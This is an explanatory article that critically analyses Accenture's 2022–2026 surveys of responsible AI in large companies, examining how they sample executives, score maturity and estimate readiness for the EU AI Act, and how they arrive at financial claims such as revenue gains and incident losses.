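# Accenture's surveys of responsible AI in companies, 2022 to 2026

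## What the surveys measure, and the 2022 study of readiness for regulation

Accenture is a professional services company that advises large businesses and governments on technology and often builds and runs the systems. Since 2022 its research arm, Accenture Research, has surveyed senior executives about responsible AI, meaning the policies, processes and technical measures by which an organisation tries to limit the harms of the AI it builds or uses. The questions cover who in a company is responsible for its AI, which safeguards it applies, and how ready it is for new laws, especially the European Union's AI Act.

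Accenture, the parent company, has 801,000 staff and had revenue of $74.2 billion in the fiscal year that ended in August 2026, according to the World Economic Forum. Accenture says its research arm has 300 researchers in 20 countries and that their work "helps our clients embrace change".

Accenture also sells those clients help with responsible AI. In a September 2021 letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology about guidance on AI risk, Accenture (2021) described its business as helping clients take up new technologies "confidently and responsibly". In May 2024 Accenture (2024) announced more advisory work on AI policies, risk assessment and testing, along with a service that monitors clients' AI systems for compliance with laws including the EU AI Act. It cited its own research, according to which only 2% of companies had fully operationalised responsible AI, and promised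 to help clients close the gap. AI as a whole has since become central to the firm's sales. Fairfield (2026), in *Accenture CEO*, reported that chief executive Julie Sweet named data and AI among the big growth drivers of the latest quarter.

A finding that few companies are ready is therefore good for Accenture's business. The finding may still be true, but readers have reason to check how Accenture arrived at each figure, and in particular who decided what counts as "ready".

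### The terms

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), an academic account of Accenture's early 2024 survey, points out that responsible AI has no generally accepted definition. Many definitions list practices without saying what the practices have in common. One that BCG (2022) published with MIT Sloan Management Review begins "a framework with principles, policies, tools, and processes". An executive who tells a surveyor that the company "has responsible AI" might mean a page of principles on the website or a test that every model must pass before release.

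Surveys can avoid this problem by asking about particular practices and turning the answers into a score. A maturity model is a scale of defined stages, and the score determines which stage the organisation is at. Reuel and colleagues use five stages, from "Initial", where a company has almost nothing in place, to "Optimized". They score organisational and operational maturity separately. Organisational maturity covers governance, such as executive sponsorship, risk processes, procurement and training. Operational maturity covers the measures that a company applies to its AI systems, such as bias mitigation or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Lu, Zhu, Xu and colleagues note in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) that a maturity score depends on which dimensions the model includes and how it rates them.

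A measure is fully operationalised when a company requires it and uses it across all relevant AI systems. A bias test that one team runs on one model does not meet this definition, nor does a company-wide plan to begin testing next year.

All the surveys rely on self-reports by senior executives, who often describe work they are responsible for, and no outsider checks their answers. Reuel and colleagues name two familiar distortions: social-desirability bias (the tendency to give the answer that looks good) and a general lean towards positive responses.

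### The EU AI Act in mid-2022

When Accenture ran its first study, the AI Act was still a proposal, which the European Commission had published in April 2021. According to the Library of Congress's summary, *European Union* (2021), the proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban a few uses, among them social scoring by public authorities. "High-risk" systems, including those for recruitment, education and policing, would need good-quality data, technical documentation, record keeping and human oversight, and would have to pass a conformity assessment before sale. Some other systems would only have to meet transparency requirements. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

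The proposal also applied to companies outside Europe if they sold AI systems in the EU or if people in the EU used the output. It therefore made sense to ask executives in other parts of the world about the bill.

The text of the Act was still being negotiated in 2022. Agence Europe reported that two committees of the European Parliament debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June. The member states' governments agreed their position only that December, according to the Council of the EU's *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), and the Parliament had not yet adopted its own. The governments' version narrowed the definition of an AI system and added provisions for general-purpose AI, so the range of products the law would cover was still changing. The Act came into force in August 2024 and, after amendments in 2026, will apply in full only from August 2028, according to the timeline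 in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

### What the 850 executives answered

The 2022 study, *From AI Compliance to Competitive Advantage*, draws on answers from 850 C-suite executives (chief executives and other top managers) in 17 countries. Accenture wanted to learn what companies thought of AI regulation and to assess how ready they were to comply with it.

insideBIGDATA's *New Accenture Research on Responsible AI Reveals How Organizations Can Prepare* (2022) reports that 97% of respondents expected regulation to affect them "to some extent", and 95% thought that the EU proposal would affect at least part of their business. Both statements were easy to agree with, since even a company with one small European subsidiary could truthfully do so.

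Future regulation of AI was a company-wide priority for 77% of companies, and 80% planned, by 2024, to set aside at least 10% of their AI budget for complying with it. The second figure describes an intention, and it is not always reported accurately. Scoop's *'Responsible AI' Foundation Vital For New Zealand Organisations* first reports that 80% of companies plan to *increase* investment in responsible AI, and gives the budget version further down. The two versions differ because a company that already spent 10% of its AI budget on compliance could answer yes to the budget question without planning any increase.

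Executives worried mainly about the law-making itself, with 35% citing uncertainty over how and when the rules would arrive and 34% citing inconsistent standards across regions. Both worries were reasonable given the state of the bill. AI Data & Analytics Network's *New Research from Accenture Shows Only 6% of Enterprises are Ready* reports that many also saw benefits: 43% thought regulation would improve their ability to industrialise and scale AI, 41% thought it could help them attract or keep talent, and 36% expected opportunities for competitive advantage. Accenture has said that many organisations regard regulation as a boon. "Many" is fair, though fewer than half of the executives expected each benefit.

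The answers about actual arrangements inside companies were much less cheerful. insideBIGDATA lists them:

- 55% had no specific roles for responsible AI.
- 30% had no active performance indicators for it.
- 77% both used and provided AI, yet only 12% required their suppliers to comply with responsible AI standards.
- 4% had a cross-functional responsible AI team.

The last of these is hard to interpret. Two years later, Reuel and colleagues found a "cross-discipline" team at 51.8% of companies, a rise so steep that the two surveys probably counted different things.

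### The meaning of the 6%

Most of the attention went to one figure, which has been reported in more than one way. insideBIGDATA opens by reporting that only 6% of companies were "fully prepared to accommodate near-term and ongoing regulatory changes". Its list of findings then says that 94% struggled "to operationalize across all key elements of Responsible AI". These appear to be the same result, since the two percentages add up to 100.

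The descriptions mean different things. A company is prepared for regulation if it can meet a particular set of legal duties, but having responsible AI in operation throughout depends on the company's practices, whatever the law requires. A bank that tests every model for bias and has staff review every automated refusal has such practices, but it would fail the legal check if it had never put together the technical documentation required under the EU proposal. A manufacturer whose only AI forecasts demand for spare parts would have had few or no duties under the proposal, so it could call itself fully prepared with hardly any responsible AI programme.

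Accenture's *The Art of AI Maturity*, a June 2022 report that draws on the same study, describes the 6% in a third way, as companies that "had already implemented responsible AI practices", and adds that 42% aspired to do so by the end of 2024. But if 55% of companies had no specific roles for responsible AI and 30% had no active indicators, far more than 6% had implemented some practices, so the description makes sense only if it means all the practices. Even if all of the 42% met their goal, at most 48% of companies would have been where Accenture thought they should be by the end of 2024, whereas 80% planned to spend a tenth of their AI budget on compliance by that year.

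AI Data & Analytics Network writes that 6% "stated that they were fully prepared", which would mean the figure came from a single question. But the phrase "across all key elements" suggests a score built from several answers. Neither account gives the question or the scoring rule.

If executives rated their own readiness, the true share was probably below 6%, because people tend to overstate such things in self-reports. It is also unclear what "fully prepared" could mean for a law with thousands of amendments pending. If the figure is a composite, it depends heavily on how many elements a company must have. Accenture's advice in the study has four pillars, which are principles and governance, risk management, technology tools, and culture and training. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies had each of the four in place and that having one made the others no more likely. The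 share with all four would be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. Good practices tend to cluster, so the actual share would be higher, but a test that requires every element can produce an alarmingly low figure even when companies' practices are fairly ordinary.

Other surveys got higher numbers. Boston Consulting Group's *Responsible AI Belongs on the CEO Agenda* reports that 28% of 2,700 executives called their organisation fully prepared for new regulation, when the rules were "just starting to take shape". BCG's 2022 study with MIT Sloan Management Review, which surveyed 1,093 executives, found comprehensive responsible AI programmes at 25% of organisations. BCG is also a consulting firm that recommends a responsible AI programme as the way to prepare, so a commercial interest doesn't by itself explain why Accenture's figure is so low. The surveys also differ in their samples and wording. Together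 they give some confidence that most large companies in 2022 did not consider themselves ready, but much less confidence in the exact figure of 6%.

### "Responsible by design" and revenue growth

The study's subtitle introduced "responsible by design", a phrase that Accenture used repeatedly that year. Accenture defines it as designing, developing and deploying AI "with good intention to empower employees and businesses", and with a fair impact on customers and society. The idea is to build safeguards in from the start, so that a company doesn't have to add them when a law arrives. Ray Eitel-Porter, then Accenture's global lead for responsible AI, told insideBIGDATA that companies should start early because the EU proposal allowed a two-year grace period, and in Accenture's experience large companies could need at least that long to comply.

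The claim that this also pays comes from *The Art of AI Maturity*, which uses a different survey. Accenture surveyed 1,615 executives at 1,176 large companies in August and September 2021. It searched more than 80 capabilities for those that best predicted whether a company earned a large share of its revenue with the help of AI. The report describes 17 key capabilities. Accenture combined its results into two indexes, one for foundations such as cloud platforms and data management and one for "differentiation" capabilities such as strategy and senior sponsorship, and sorted the companies by whether they were in the top quarter on each.

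| Group | Share of companies | Top quarter on | Median maturity score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievers | 12% | both indexes | 64 |
| Innovators | 13% | differentiation only | 50 |
| Builders | 12% | foundations only | 44 |
| Experimenters | 63% | neither | 29 |

Accenture reports that Achievers were 53% more likely than Builders and Innovators to be responsible by design, and that their revenue growth had been 50% greater than that of their peers. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that responsible AI made these companies grow.

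Responsible AI is part of how Accenture defines the Achievers. Two of the 17 capabilities are "Responsible AI" and "Responsible AI—Change", the latter meaning improvement between 2018 and 2021. Companies chosen for their average score across 17 capabilities will usually beat the others on any one of them, so the Achievers' better results on responsible AI are in large part a consequence of how Accenture chose them.

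The growth figure, meanwhile, belongs to the whole bundle. Accenture estimated it with a regression of this form:

Revenue growth = β₀ + β₁X + β₂(Achiever) + error

X stands for industry, company size and location, and "Achiever" is 1 for companies in that group and 0 for the rest. The coefficient β₂ measures how much faster Achievers grew than other companies with the same X. Responsible AI has no term of its own, so the equation can't separate its contribution from that of the other capabilities, in which Achievers also differed considerably. Senior leaders sponsored the AI strategy at 83% of Achievers and 56% of Experimenters, and AI training was mandatory for most employees at 78% of Achievers and 51% of Experimenters. Achievers had also raised AI's share of their technology budgets from 14% in 2018 to 28% in 2021.

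The dates are also a problem. The 50% premium is for 2019, before the pandemic, but the survey that identified the Achievers took place in 2021, so some of the responsible AI practices it recorded may have begun after the growth they are supposed to explain. The growth could easily have led to the practices instead, since a company whose revenue is rising quickly can afford ethics staff, audits and training.

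Accenture's press release, *More Than 60% of Companies Are Only Experimenting with AI*, describes the Achievers' maturity score only as "correlating with" higher growth. But Nick Mulcahy, Accenture's country manager in New Zealand, later told businesses there that companies adopting a responsible AI framework before regulation would significantly outperform their competitors, Scoop reported. He cited the 50% figure in support.

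## The 2024 survey with Stanford University: method, scores and results

Accenture's next survey was larger than the 2022 study and far better documented. Researchers at Stanford University helped write the questionnaire. Reuel and colleagues published the full questionnaire and scoring rules in an academic paper, released as a preprint in October 2024 and in a conference version in June 2025. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence* covers the same data for business readers, with a different scoring system. Accenture paid for the collaboration, and four of the paper's seven authors worked there.

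### Who answered

The survey covers 1,000 companies, each with yearly revenue of at least $500 million, in 19 industries. An outside firm recruited respondents through LinkedIn, partnerships and other channels, rewarded them for taking part, and collected the answers in early 2024. One senior person from each company completed the questionnaire, which took 25 to 30 minutes. Reuel and colleagues describe the respondents as C-suite executives, though board members and directors of AI engineering were also eligible. The researchers screened for unusually fast or uniform answers.

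The questionnaire ended early for respondents who had no insight into their company's decisions on responsible AI, and for those whose company used no AI or planned to have no AI systems in the next two years. It also ended early for those who considered none of the listed AI risks relevant and expected no AI regulation within five years. Accenture also says it excluded companies with no responsible AI initiatives from its analysis.

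These rules make sense for getting informed answers, but they probably raise the scores. An executive may see no responsible AI decisions because the company makes hardly any. Companies with no initiatives at all would have scored near zero, and they are not a small group. Accenture's *From AI compliance to competitive advantage* (2022) reports that 25% of respondents had yet to establish any meaningful responsible AI capabilities. In the 2024 results, no company is at the lowest level of organisational maturity, which would be surprising in a random sample of large companies.

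Reuel and colleagues warn that the sample is not representative, leaves out smaller companies, and suffers from convenience sampling (taking whoever is easy to reach), self-selection and non-response. An executive who is proud of the company's programme is more likely to spend half an hour describing it. Self-reported answers are also subjective and tend to make the company look better, and national culture may affect how people use the scales. Some questions had no "not applicable" option, so a company with no use for a measure had to report that it didn't apply it, which would lower its score. The researchers used anonymity, pre-testing and reverse-coded questions to limit these distortions, and they advise caution in extending the findings to other companies.

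### How the scores work

Most questions about organisational maturity offer five answers, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. On training, for instance, a company gets 0 if it has none and 25 if individual projects arrange their own. It gets 50 for high-level guidance to the staff responsible, 75 for one-time training tailored to their roles, and 100 if that training is ongoing. The organisational score is the simple average of the scores on these questions.

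The operational maturity score is the percentage of 44 measures, including red teaming, version control and carbon impact statements, that a company has in full use. For each measure, the executive answering the questionnaire chooses between "not applied", "assess", "ad hoc", "rolling out" and "fully operationalised". The last answer scores 100 points and the other four score 0.

That percentage covers only the risks that the company itself named as relevant. A company that named only environmental risk and fully used all five environmental measures would score 100. One that named reliability and accountability and fully used nine of their 13 measures would score 69, although it had more safeguards and had considered more risks. In the survey, each additional risk a company named was associated with an operational score 0.65 points lower. Reuel and colleagues suggest this is because managing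 many risks is complex and expensive. That may be true, but companies that overlook risks are also scored on fewer measures. Accenture thinks most companies underestimate their exposure, since they picked an average of only 4.4 of the 13 risks listed.

For its own report, Accenture added a third score, for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Here the questionnaire asks companies to tick the kinds of safeguard they "have in place", such as testing, filters or monitoring, without asking how widely they use them. Accenture then averages the three scores with equal weight and sorts companies into four stages:

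- **Principles:** the company has ethical guidelines, but its efforts are ad hoc.
- **Program:** it has a strategy, a process for assessing risks and a governance structure, but few tools to back them up.
- **Practice:** it applies its measures systematically across the organisation.
- **Pioneer:** it has fully operationalised its efforts and also prepares for risks that have yet to appear.

A hypothetical retailer that scores 70 for organisational maturity, 35 for operational maturity and 40 for generative AI would be "Managed" on the paper's organisational scale and "Assessing" on its operational one, which shows that its governance is well ahead of its safeguards. In Accenture's report, its overall score would be (70 + 35 + 40) ÷ 3 = 48.3, which places it at the "program" stage but hides the low operational score. Accenture acknowledges that the overall figure "obscures the substantial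 differences" between the components, and it also reports them separately.

### The results

The table gives the paper's results for each level. A diagram in Accenture's report puts the boundaries between its stages at 25, 50 and 75 points. But the report's shares for organisational and operational maturity almost exactly match those given by the paper's boundaries when the two lowest levels are merged, so the last column is based on that match.

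| Level in the paper | Score | Organisational | Operational | Accenture's stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0–12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% | Principles |
| Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% | Principles |
| Determined | 37.5–62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% | Program |
| Managed | 62.5–87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% | Practice |
| Optimized | 87.5–100 | 8.9% | 0.8% | Pioneer |

No company reached the top level on both scales. On the organisational scale, 8.9% of the 1,000 companies reached it, and on the other, only eight did (0.8%). If the two scores were independent, less than one company would be expected to reach the top level on both, so finding none is not very surprising.

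Accenture's overall score places 8% of companies at the principles stage, 78% at program, 14% at practice and none at pioneer. The overall score is an average, which pulls companies towards the middle. If the pioneer stage begins at 87.5, a company with perfect scores for governance and generative AI would still need an operational score of at least 62.5 to reach it, and only 6.8% of companies scored that high.

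The sample is too small for much comparison between industries. The survey covered about 50 companies in each of 19 industries, so one company changes an industry's result by roughly two percentage points. Reuel and colleagues name healthcare and life sciences among the more mature industries and utilities among the less mature. Accenture says it found no significant differences across industries, but it also ranks some of them.

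### Is governance really ahead of practice?

About 72% of companies are at the top two levels for organisational maturity, but only about 7% are for operational maturity. Reuel and colleagues interpret this as a gap between planning and execution, and worry that companies may look better prepared than they are. The gap is probably the survey's most important finding, but a good part of it comes from the scoring. For example, a company gets 75 points for a risk management framework it is still rolling out, but none for red teaming at the same stage.

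The paper gives the full spread of answers for two groups of measures, those on data quality and those on how people use or misuse AI systems, so these can be rescored under the more generous rule. On average, about 46% of companies had a measure in full use, 33% were rolling it out, 16% used it ad hoc and 5% were assessing it. That gives a score of 46 under the all-or-nothing rule and about 79 under the more generous one, which awards 100, 75, 50 and 25 points for the same answers. The average organisational score was about 70, judging from the paper's regressions, so the more generous rule puts these measures above it instead of below.

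Companies did worse on the other groups of measures, which cover reliability, transparency, accountability, cybersecurity and the environment. Between 13% and 41% of companies reported full use of each measure in these groups. The paper doesn't break down the remaining answers, and some of the gap between the groups may well persist in them.

The average operational score of around 35 is informative on its own, since it means that companies had about a third of the relevant measures in full use, according to their executives. It is much harder to justify comparing it with an organisational score of 70 and calling the difference a failure of execution, because partial adoption counts for more in the organisational score. Strict scoring of safeguards is defensible, since red teaming one system in ten does nothing for the other nine. But a risk management framework that has reached one department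 in ten is no better, and it gets most of the points.

### Risks, regulation and who is responsible

Executives most often named privacy and data governance as a relevant risk (51%), followed by security (47%), reliability (45%) and transparency (44%). Executives at 29% of companies named discrimination and unfairness, the main subject of much of the academic writing on responsible AI. Executives were asked which risks were relevant to their company's AI, and that depends on what the AI does. For example, a mining company that uses AI to schedule maintenance has little reason to select discrimination.

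Accenture reports that 77% of companies either already faced AI regulation or expected to within five years. Only 22% said they already faced it, while 45% expected it within three years. In 2022, 97% thought regulation would affect them "to some extent", but the 2024 question was narrower and covered only specific rules or legal liabilities for AI.

The paper also reports that 88% of organisations hold the developers of foundation models responsible for the risks of generative AI. (Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products.) According to the questionnaire in the preprint by Reuel and colleagues, executives had to agree or disagree that developers, rather than the organisations using the models, "will be responsible for the mitigation of all associated risks". Respondents could agree with this prediction without thinking the arrangement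 fair. The question also offered no option for shared responsibility, and people tend to agree with statements presented to them in surveys.

Responses to another item in the same list suggest that this tendency mattered. According to the paper, 72% agreed that employees and end-users will play a pivotal role in identifying and mitigating risks. (Accenture's report gives 92% for what appears to be the same item.) At least 60% of companies must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible if, for instance, staff spot the errors and developers fix them, but the responses don't show that companies have firmly decided to leave the whole problem to their suppliers.

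### Progress since 2022

Accenture reports that 76% of companies have fully operationalised their governance model for responsible AI, "a dramatic increase from just 31% two years ago". It gives no source for the 31%, but the figure is consistent with its 2022 study, in which nearly 70% of respondents had no "fully operationalized and integrated" governance model.

The 2022 study covered 17 countries, compared with 22 in 2024, and included the quarter of companies with no meaningful capabilities, whereas in 2024 Accenture removed companies with no initiatives. If none of that quarter had a working governance model in 2022, excluding them would raise that year's figure from 31% to 41% (31 ÷ 75). The exclusion could account for about ten of the 45 points of apparent progress, which still leaves a large rise.

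The 76% may be too high. Two answers qualify as fully operationalised, and even the lower one describes a model in use across the whole organisation, with clear roles, tracking, performance indicators and incentives for front-line staff. It would be surprising if three-quarters of large companies had all of that in early 2024. BCG (2021) had warned that many large organisations overestimate their responsible AI maturity, and executives had more reason to give a flattering answer in 2024 than in 2022 because AI had become a top priority for boards.

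Other comparisons in the report have similar problems. Accenture says the share of companies with a fully operationalised risk management framework rose from 48% to 69%. But the 2022 study found that 47% of companies had "defined" or "developed" such a framework, which is an easier test. If that is the baseline, the change of wording understates the progress and the change of sample overstates it, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger. The evidence for the steep rise in cross-functional teams is even weaker, because a chart in the paper's appendix gives nearly the same percentages for different answers.

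In 2022, about 80% of companies planned to put at least a tenth of their AI budget into meeting regulatory requirements by 2024. In early 2024, 42% were spending more than a tenth on responsible AI, and 79% planned to do so within two years. The questions were not identical and 2024 had barely begun, but many companies seem to have postponed the target.

Some of the progress is surely real. Between the surveys, generative AI arrived and the EU agreed on the AI Act. Both gave companies reasons to act, but the surveys can't show how much companies did.

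### The sign of the regulation result

Reuel and colleagues also tested whether companies that face regulation are more mature. They report a negative correlation between regulatory exposure and both kinds of maturity, but the printed questionnaire suggests that the correlation is positive. If so, the result doesn't support their suggestion that exposure to regulation makes it harder to put safeguards in place.

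The analysis is a regression with one explanatory variable, the answer to the question about expected regulation:

Maturity score = β₀ + β₁ × (answer code) + error

The estimate of β₁ is −2.13 for organisational maturity and −2.30 for operational maturity. In the preprint, Reuel and colleagues code the answers as 1 for "already subject" to regulation, 2 for within three years, 3 for within five years, 4 for "no" and 5 for "unsure", so a higher code means less exposure. If they used these codes unchanged in the regression, the negative coefficients mean that companies with less exposure have lower scores. The regression would then predict an organisational score of 72.8 for a company already subject to regulation and 66.4 for one that expects none, and operational scores of 39.6 and 32.7.

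The conference version has the same coefficients and the same interpretation. It drops the numbers from the answer options and mentions no recoding.

One can check which codes the authors probably used. In an ordinary regression of this kind, the standard error of β₀ divided by the standard error of β₁, squared, equals the average of the squared codes. The printed errors for organisational maturity give (0.998 ÷ 0.386)² ≈ 6.7. According to the paper, 22% of companies chose "already subject", 45% within three years, 9% within five years, 22% "no" and 1% "unsure". With the codes as printed, the average square is

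0.22 × 1 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.09 × 9 + 0.22 × 16 + 0.01 × 25 ≈ 6.6

and the small difference is within rounding. Reversing all five codes would give more than 14. Reversing the first four and dropping "unsure" would give about 8.3. The regression for operational maturity also yields 6.7. It is therefore likely, though only the authors could confirm it, that they used the codes unchanged and misread the sign.

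The corrected reading also fits better with the rest of their paper, where they attribute the high maturity of healthcare and technology companies partly to regulatory demands. Accenture likewise remarks that Singapore, Japan, India and Germany do well, as expected of countries that have AI regulation or are exploring it.

These results do not show that regulation makes companies responsible. Judging by the size of the coefficients and their errors, the answers account for only about 3% of the variation in organisational scores and 2% in operational scores. Causation could also run the other way, since a company with a strong compliance department is more likely to know which laws apply to it.

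## The late 2024 survey with Amazon Web Services: does responsible AI pay?

In autumn 2024 Accenture and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, surveyed companies about what responsible AI was worth to them. Accenture's earlier surveys had mostly covered what companies had in place. In Accenture's *Thrive with responsible AI* (2024), the two firms argue that responsible AI "actively drives value".

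Accenture surveyed 1,009 executives in September and October, in 15 countries and 21 industries. Their companies all had revenue above $1 billion, twice the minimum in the Stanford survey. The report doesn't include the questionnaire, so readers can't see the exact question behind most of its results.

### Pauses, readiness and maturity

The report's first result is that 74% of organisations had temporarily paused at least one AI project in the past year, but it isn't clear which organisations this covers. The sentence begins "Among those flagging AI risks", directly after a remark about Fortune 500 companies that list AI as a risk in their annual reports. The infographic for Accenture's *Thrive with responsible AI* gives the figure as 74% of all surveyed organisations, and Accenture's web summary adds that they paused "due to risks". If 80% of respondents had flagged risks, for example,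 74% of those would be only 59% of the sample. A pause isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a company that reviews its AI projects will find reasons to stop some that a company with no review may miss.

Less than 1% of organisations felt fully prepared to adapt to new AI laws over the next five years. The figure in the 2022 study was 6%, but the new question also covered laws that nobody had written yet, so companies had not necessarily become less prepared.

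Accenture also reports that 72% of companies had started on responsible AI no more than two years earlier. The phrase "less than 2 years ago" in its chart title is wrong, because 31% chose exactly two years and only 41% had started more recently. These answers imply that about 55% had started by autumn 2022, but 75% of companies in the 2022 study already had some meaningful capabilities. The new survey's question was about formal steps towards an organisation-wide plan, so some companies probably had safeguards before they had a plan.

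No company had reached stage 4, the pioneer stage. None had in the Stanford survey either, although Accenture now averaged only the organisational and operational scores and left out generative AI.

### Three guesses about money

Accenture's 2024 reports attach three large percentages to responsible AI. All three are averages of executives' guesses, and none is an observed outcome.

| Figure | Survey | What executives estimated |
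|---|---|---|
| 18% gain | Stanford, early 2024 | Rise in AI-related revenue once a company becomes a pioneer |
| 24% loss | Stanford, early 2024 | Fall in market capitalisation after one major AI incident |
| 31% loss | AWS, late 2024 | Fall in enterprise value after one major AI incident |

The questionnaire that Reuel and colleagues published for the Stanford survey has no questions about revenue gains or lost market value, so the wording of the questions behind the first two figures is unknown.

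Accenture defines AI-related revenue as all revenue from AI-enabled products and services. If a company earns $500 million of its $5 billion revenue this way, an 18% rise in AI-related revenue is worth $90 million, or 1.8% of its total revenue. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that responsible AI "can increase revenue by an average of 18%", which for the same company would be $900 million. No company in the survey was a pioneer, so every respondent was estimating the effect of something their own company had not done.

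The AWS survey has many more such expectations. Executives expected responsible AI to improve time-to-hire by 20%, and the quality of recruits, staff retention and the diversity of hires by 21% each. They also expected it to cut customer turnover by 21%. It would be odd for responsible AI to affect such different things almost equally, so respondents probably had no particular basis for any of the estimates and kept choosing similar moderate numbers. The report also uses 25% in two ways, as the share of organisations that expect more loyal and satisfied customers on one page, and as the increase in loyalty and satisfaction that companies expect on another.

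Accenture also presents case studies as examples of what responsible AI is worth. Mastercard stopped $20 billion of fraud with AI, and Rolls-Royce expects an AI inspection tool to save it up to £100 million over five years. Most of the gain presumably comes from the AI itself, so these cases don't show how much responsible AI adds. That would require comparing these systems with similar ones that had weaker governance.

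### How much do incidents cost?

It is tempting to read the two loss figures as a rise from 24% to 31% within a year, but they measure different things. Enterprise value includes a company's debt, minus its cash, as well as its shares. If the shares are worth $8 billion and net debt is $2 billion, a 31% loss of enterprise value is $3.1 billion, which would wipe out 39% of the share value if the debt kept its worth. The samples also differ. (For Asia Pacific, Accenture's *Leapfrog with responsible AI* gives a loss of 27% of market capitalisation.)

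In the AWS survey, 45% of organisations thought there was more than a one-in-four chance of a major AI incident within 12 months. The report doesn't make clear whether this means an incident at the respondent's own company or anywhere. If it means their own, and they assumed the average loss of 31%, they expected to lose at least 0.25 × 31%, or about 8%, of the company's value every year. It is hard to believe that nearly half of large companies expect this. Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo (2025), of the rival consultancy PwC, put the yearly chance of any harmful AI incident at 2% in *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*. They reached even that figure by multiplying the rate of reported incidents, 0.02%, by a hundred to allow for cases that never reach the public database.

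Share prices provide some evidence. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found that AI incidents cost firms an average of 21% in abnormal returns, which are returns that movements in the wider market don't explain. This is close to the executives' guess of 24%, but the study covers only five American firms, so a single collapse can dominate the average. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and also found a loss of value. The loss was larger at small firms, so the results may apply less to the companies that Accenture surveys.

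According to *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures of language models in use, a factual error by Google's chatbot Bard in a promotional video contributed to a $100 billion fall in the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet was worth over $1 trillion at the time, so it lost less than a tenth of its value. Financial loss was the main harm to the company involved in only two of the cases reviewed, though the review includes only failures that became public.

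Executives also report much smaller losses when asked about the past. EY (2025), an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 975 executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue and estimated the average loss from AI risks at $4.4 million. That is less than 0.5% of annual revenue for even the smallest of these companies. Most of these losses probably came from minor problems, so a major incident could still cause a huge loss, but the low average suggests that few companies have had one.

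### The time-to-value model

Accenture advises companies to go "all-in" and spend on responsible AI sooner. It bases the advice on a model of "time-to-value", the time from the start of the roll-out until a year's benefits cover that year's costs. The benefits are extra revenue. The costs are investment and running costs. Accenture constructs a baseline from the survey averages in four steps:

1. It sets the length of the roll-out. Executives reported their company's position today, 18 months ago and, as they expected, 18 months ahead, and on average companies took 18 months to move up a stage. The average company was at stage 2 after two years, so two more stages bring it to stage 4 after five.
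2. It estimates investment by multiplying three shares: technology spending as a share of revenue, data and AI as a share of that, and responsible AI as a share of data and AI. It assumes that the last of these grows in a straight line from zero and then stays level. With invented shares of 5%, 20% and 10%, a company with $5 billion in revenue would end up investing $5 million a year.
3. It takes executives' expectations of how full implementation would affect operating costs over the next three years, and assumes that this effect also grows in a straight line from zero.
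4. It takes their expectations of the effect on revenue, again in a straight line, and has the gains begin two years before stage 4.

Accenture acknowledges that the starting date in the last step is a hypothesis, saying that revenue "may" begin to rise when a company reaches stage 3. But in the model's timetable, stage 3 comes 18 months before stage 4. Accenture doesn't publish the averages that go into the model.

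The example company has $5 billion in yearly revenue, is two years into its roll-out and is at stage 2. Total spending is fixed, and only the timing changes. The "fresh start" case is for a company that has not begun its roll-out.

| Scenario | Timing of the spending | Roll-out ends | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Five years | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| Quick | Years 3–5 compressed into two years | Year 4 | Year 4 |
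| Slow | Years 3–5 stretched over five years | Year 7 | Year 8 |
| Fresh start | Years 1–5 compressed into three years | Year 3 | Year 3 |

In three of the four scenarios the company breaks even exactly when the roll-out ends. A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose that yearly costs are roughly level by the time the benefits begin, and that the benefits grow by the same amount each year. Then

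Break-even year = (year of stage 4) − 2 + (yearly cost ÷ yearly growth in benefits)

In the baseline, 5 = 5 − 2 + 2, so the benefits need two years to catch up with the costs. If stage 4 comes a year earlier, break-even comes a year earlier too. (The formula gives year 7 for the slow scenario. Accenture's chart has year 8, and its description of the method doesn't explain the extra year.)

This result hardly depends on the survey data. If the benefits were only half as large as executives expect, they would take four years to catch up with the costs, and the baseline company would break even in year 7. The quick company would still break even a year sooner, in year 6. Even if executives were badly wrong about the value of responsible AI, spending early would still be the better choice in the model, as long as the benefits eventually exceeded the costs.

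The advice therefore depends on whether companies can progress faster by spending sooner. The model assumes that they can, at no extra cost. If so, spending sooner is probably the right decision. But the only evidence on speed is the executives' figure of 18 months per stage, and the quick scenario requires 12. Staff need time to learn new procedures, and companies have to wait for suppliers' contracts to come up for renewal. Accenture describes a 33% acceleration, but fitting three years' spending into two raises the yearly average by 50%. A company that hurried in 2024 would also have built its compliance systems before the EU amended the AI Act in 2026.

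Accenture suggests that late starters can "leapfrog" competitors on the five-year path. A company that starts from nothing and breaks even in three years would do so at the same time as a company on the five-year path that started two years earlier. It would overtake only those that started less than two years before it.

The definition of break-even is also generous. The model compares extra revenue with the cost of responsible AI, but a company has to pay for the goods and staff behind the extra sales. Unless executives included those costs in their estimates for step 3, the real benefit is the profit. If the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar, the benefits grow a fifth as fast, and break-even in the baseline moves from year 5 to year 13 under the simplified formula. Even then, the company would only be covering that year's costs and would still have to recover the losses of earlier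 years. But the model also leaves out any savings from avoided incidents, which would bring break-even forward.

### What Accenture and AWS sell

The report recommends a "platform approach" and suggests that companies could use the Accenture Responsible AI Platform powered by AWS. Accenture (2024) announced this product on 22 August, the month before the survey began. The platform, "tuned for AWS workloads", assesses a client's maturity, screens its AI for risks, and supports testing and monitoring. The report also recommends Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, an AWS tool for restricting what AI systems produce. Two of the report's four named authors work at AWS.

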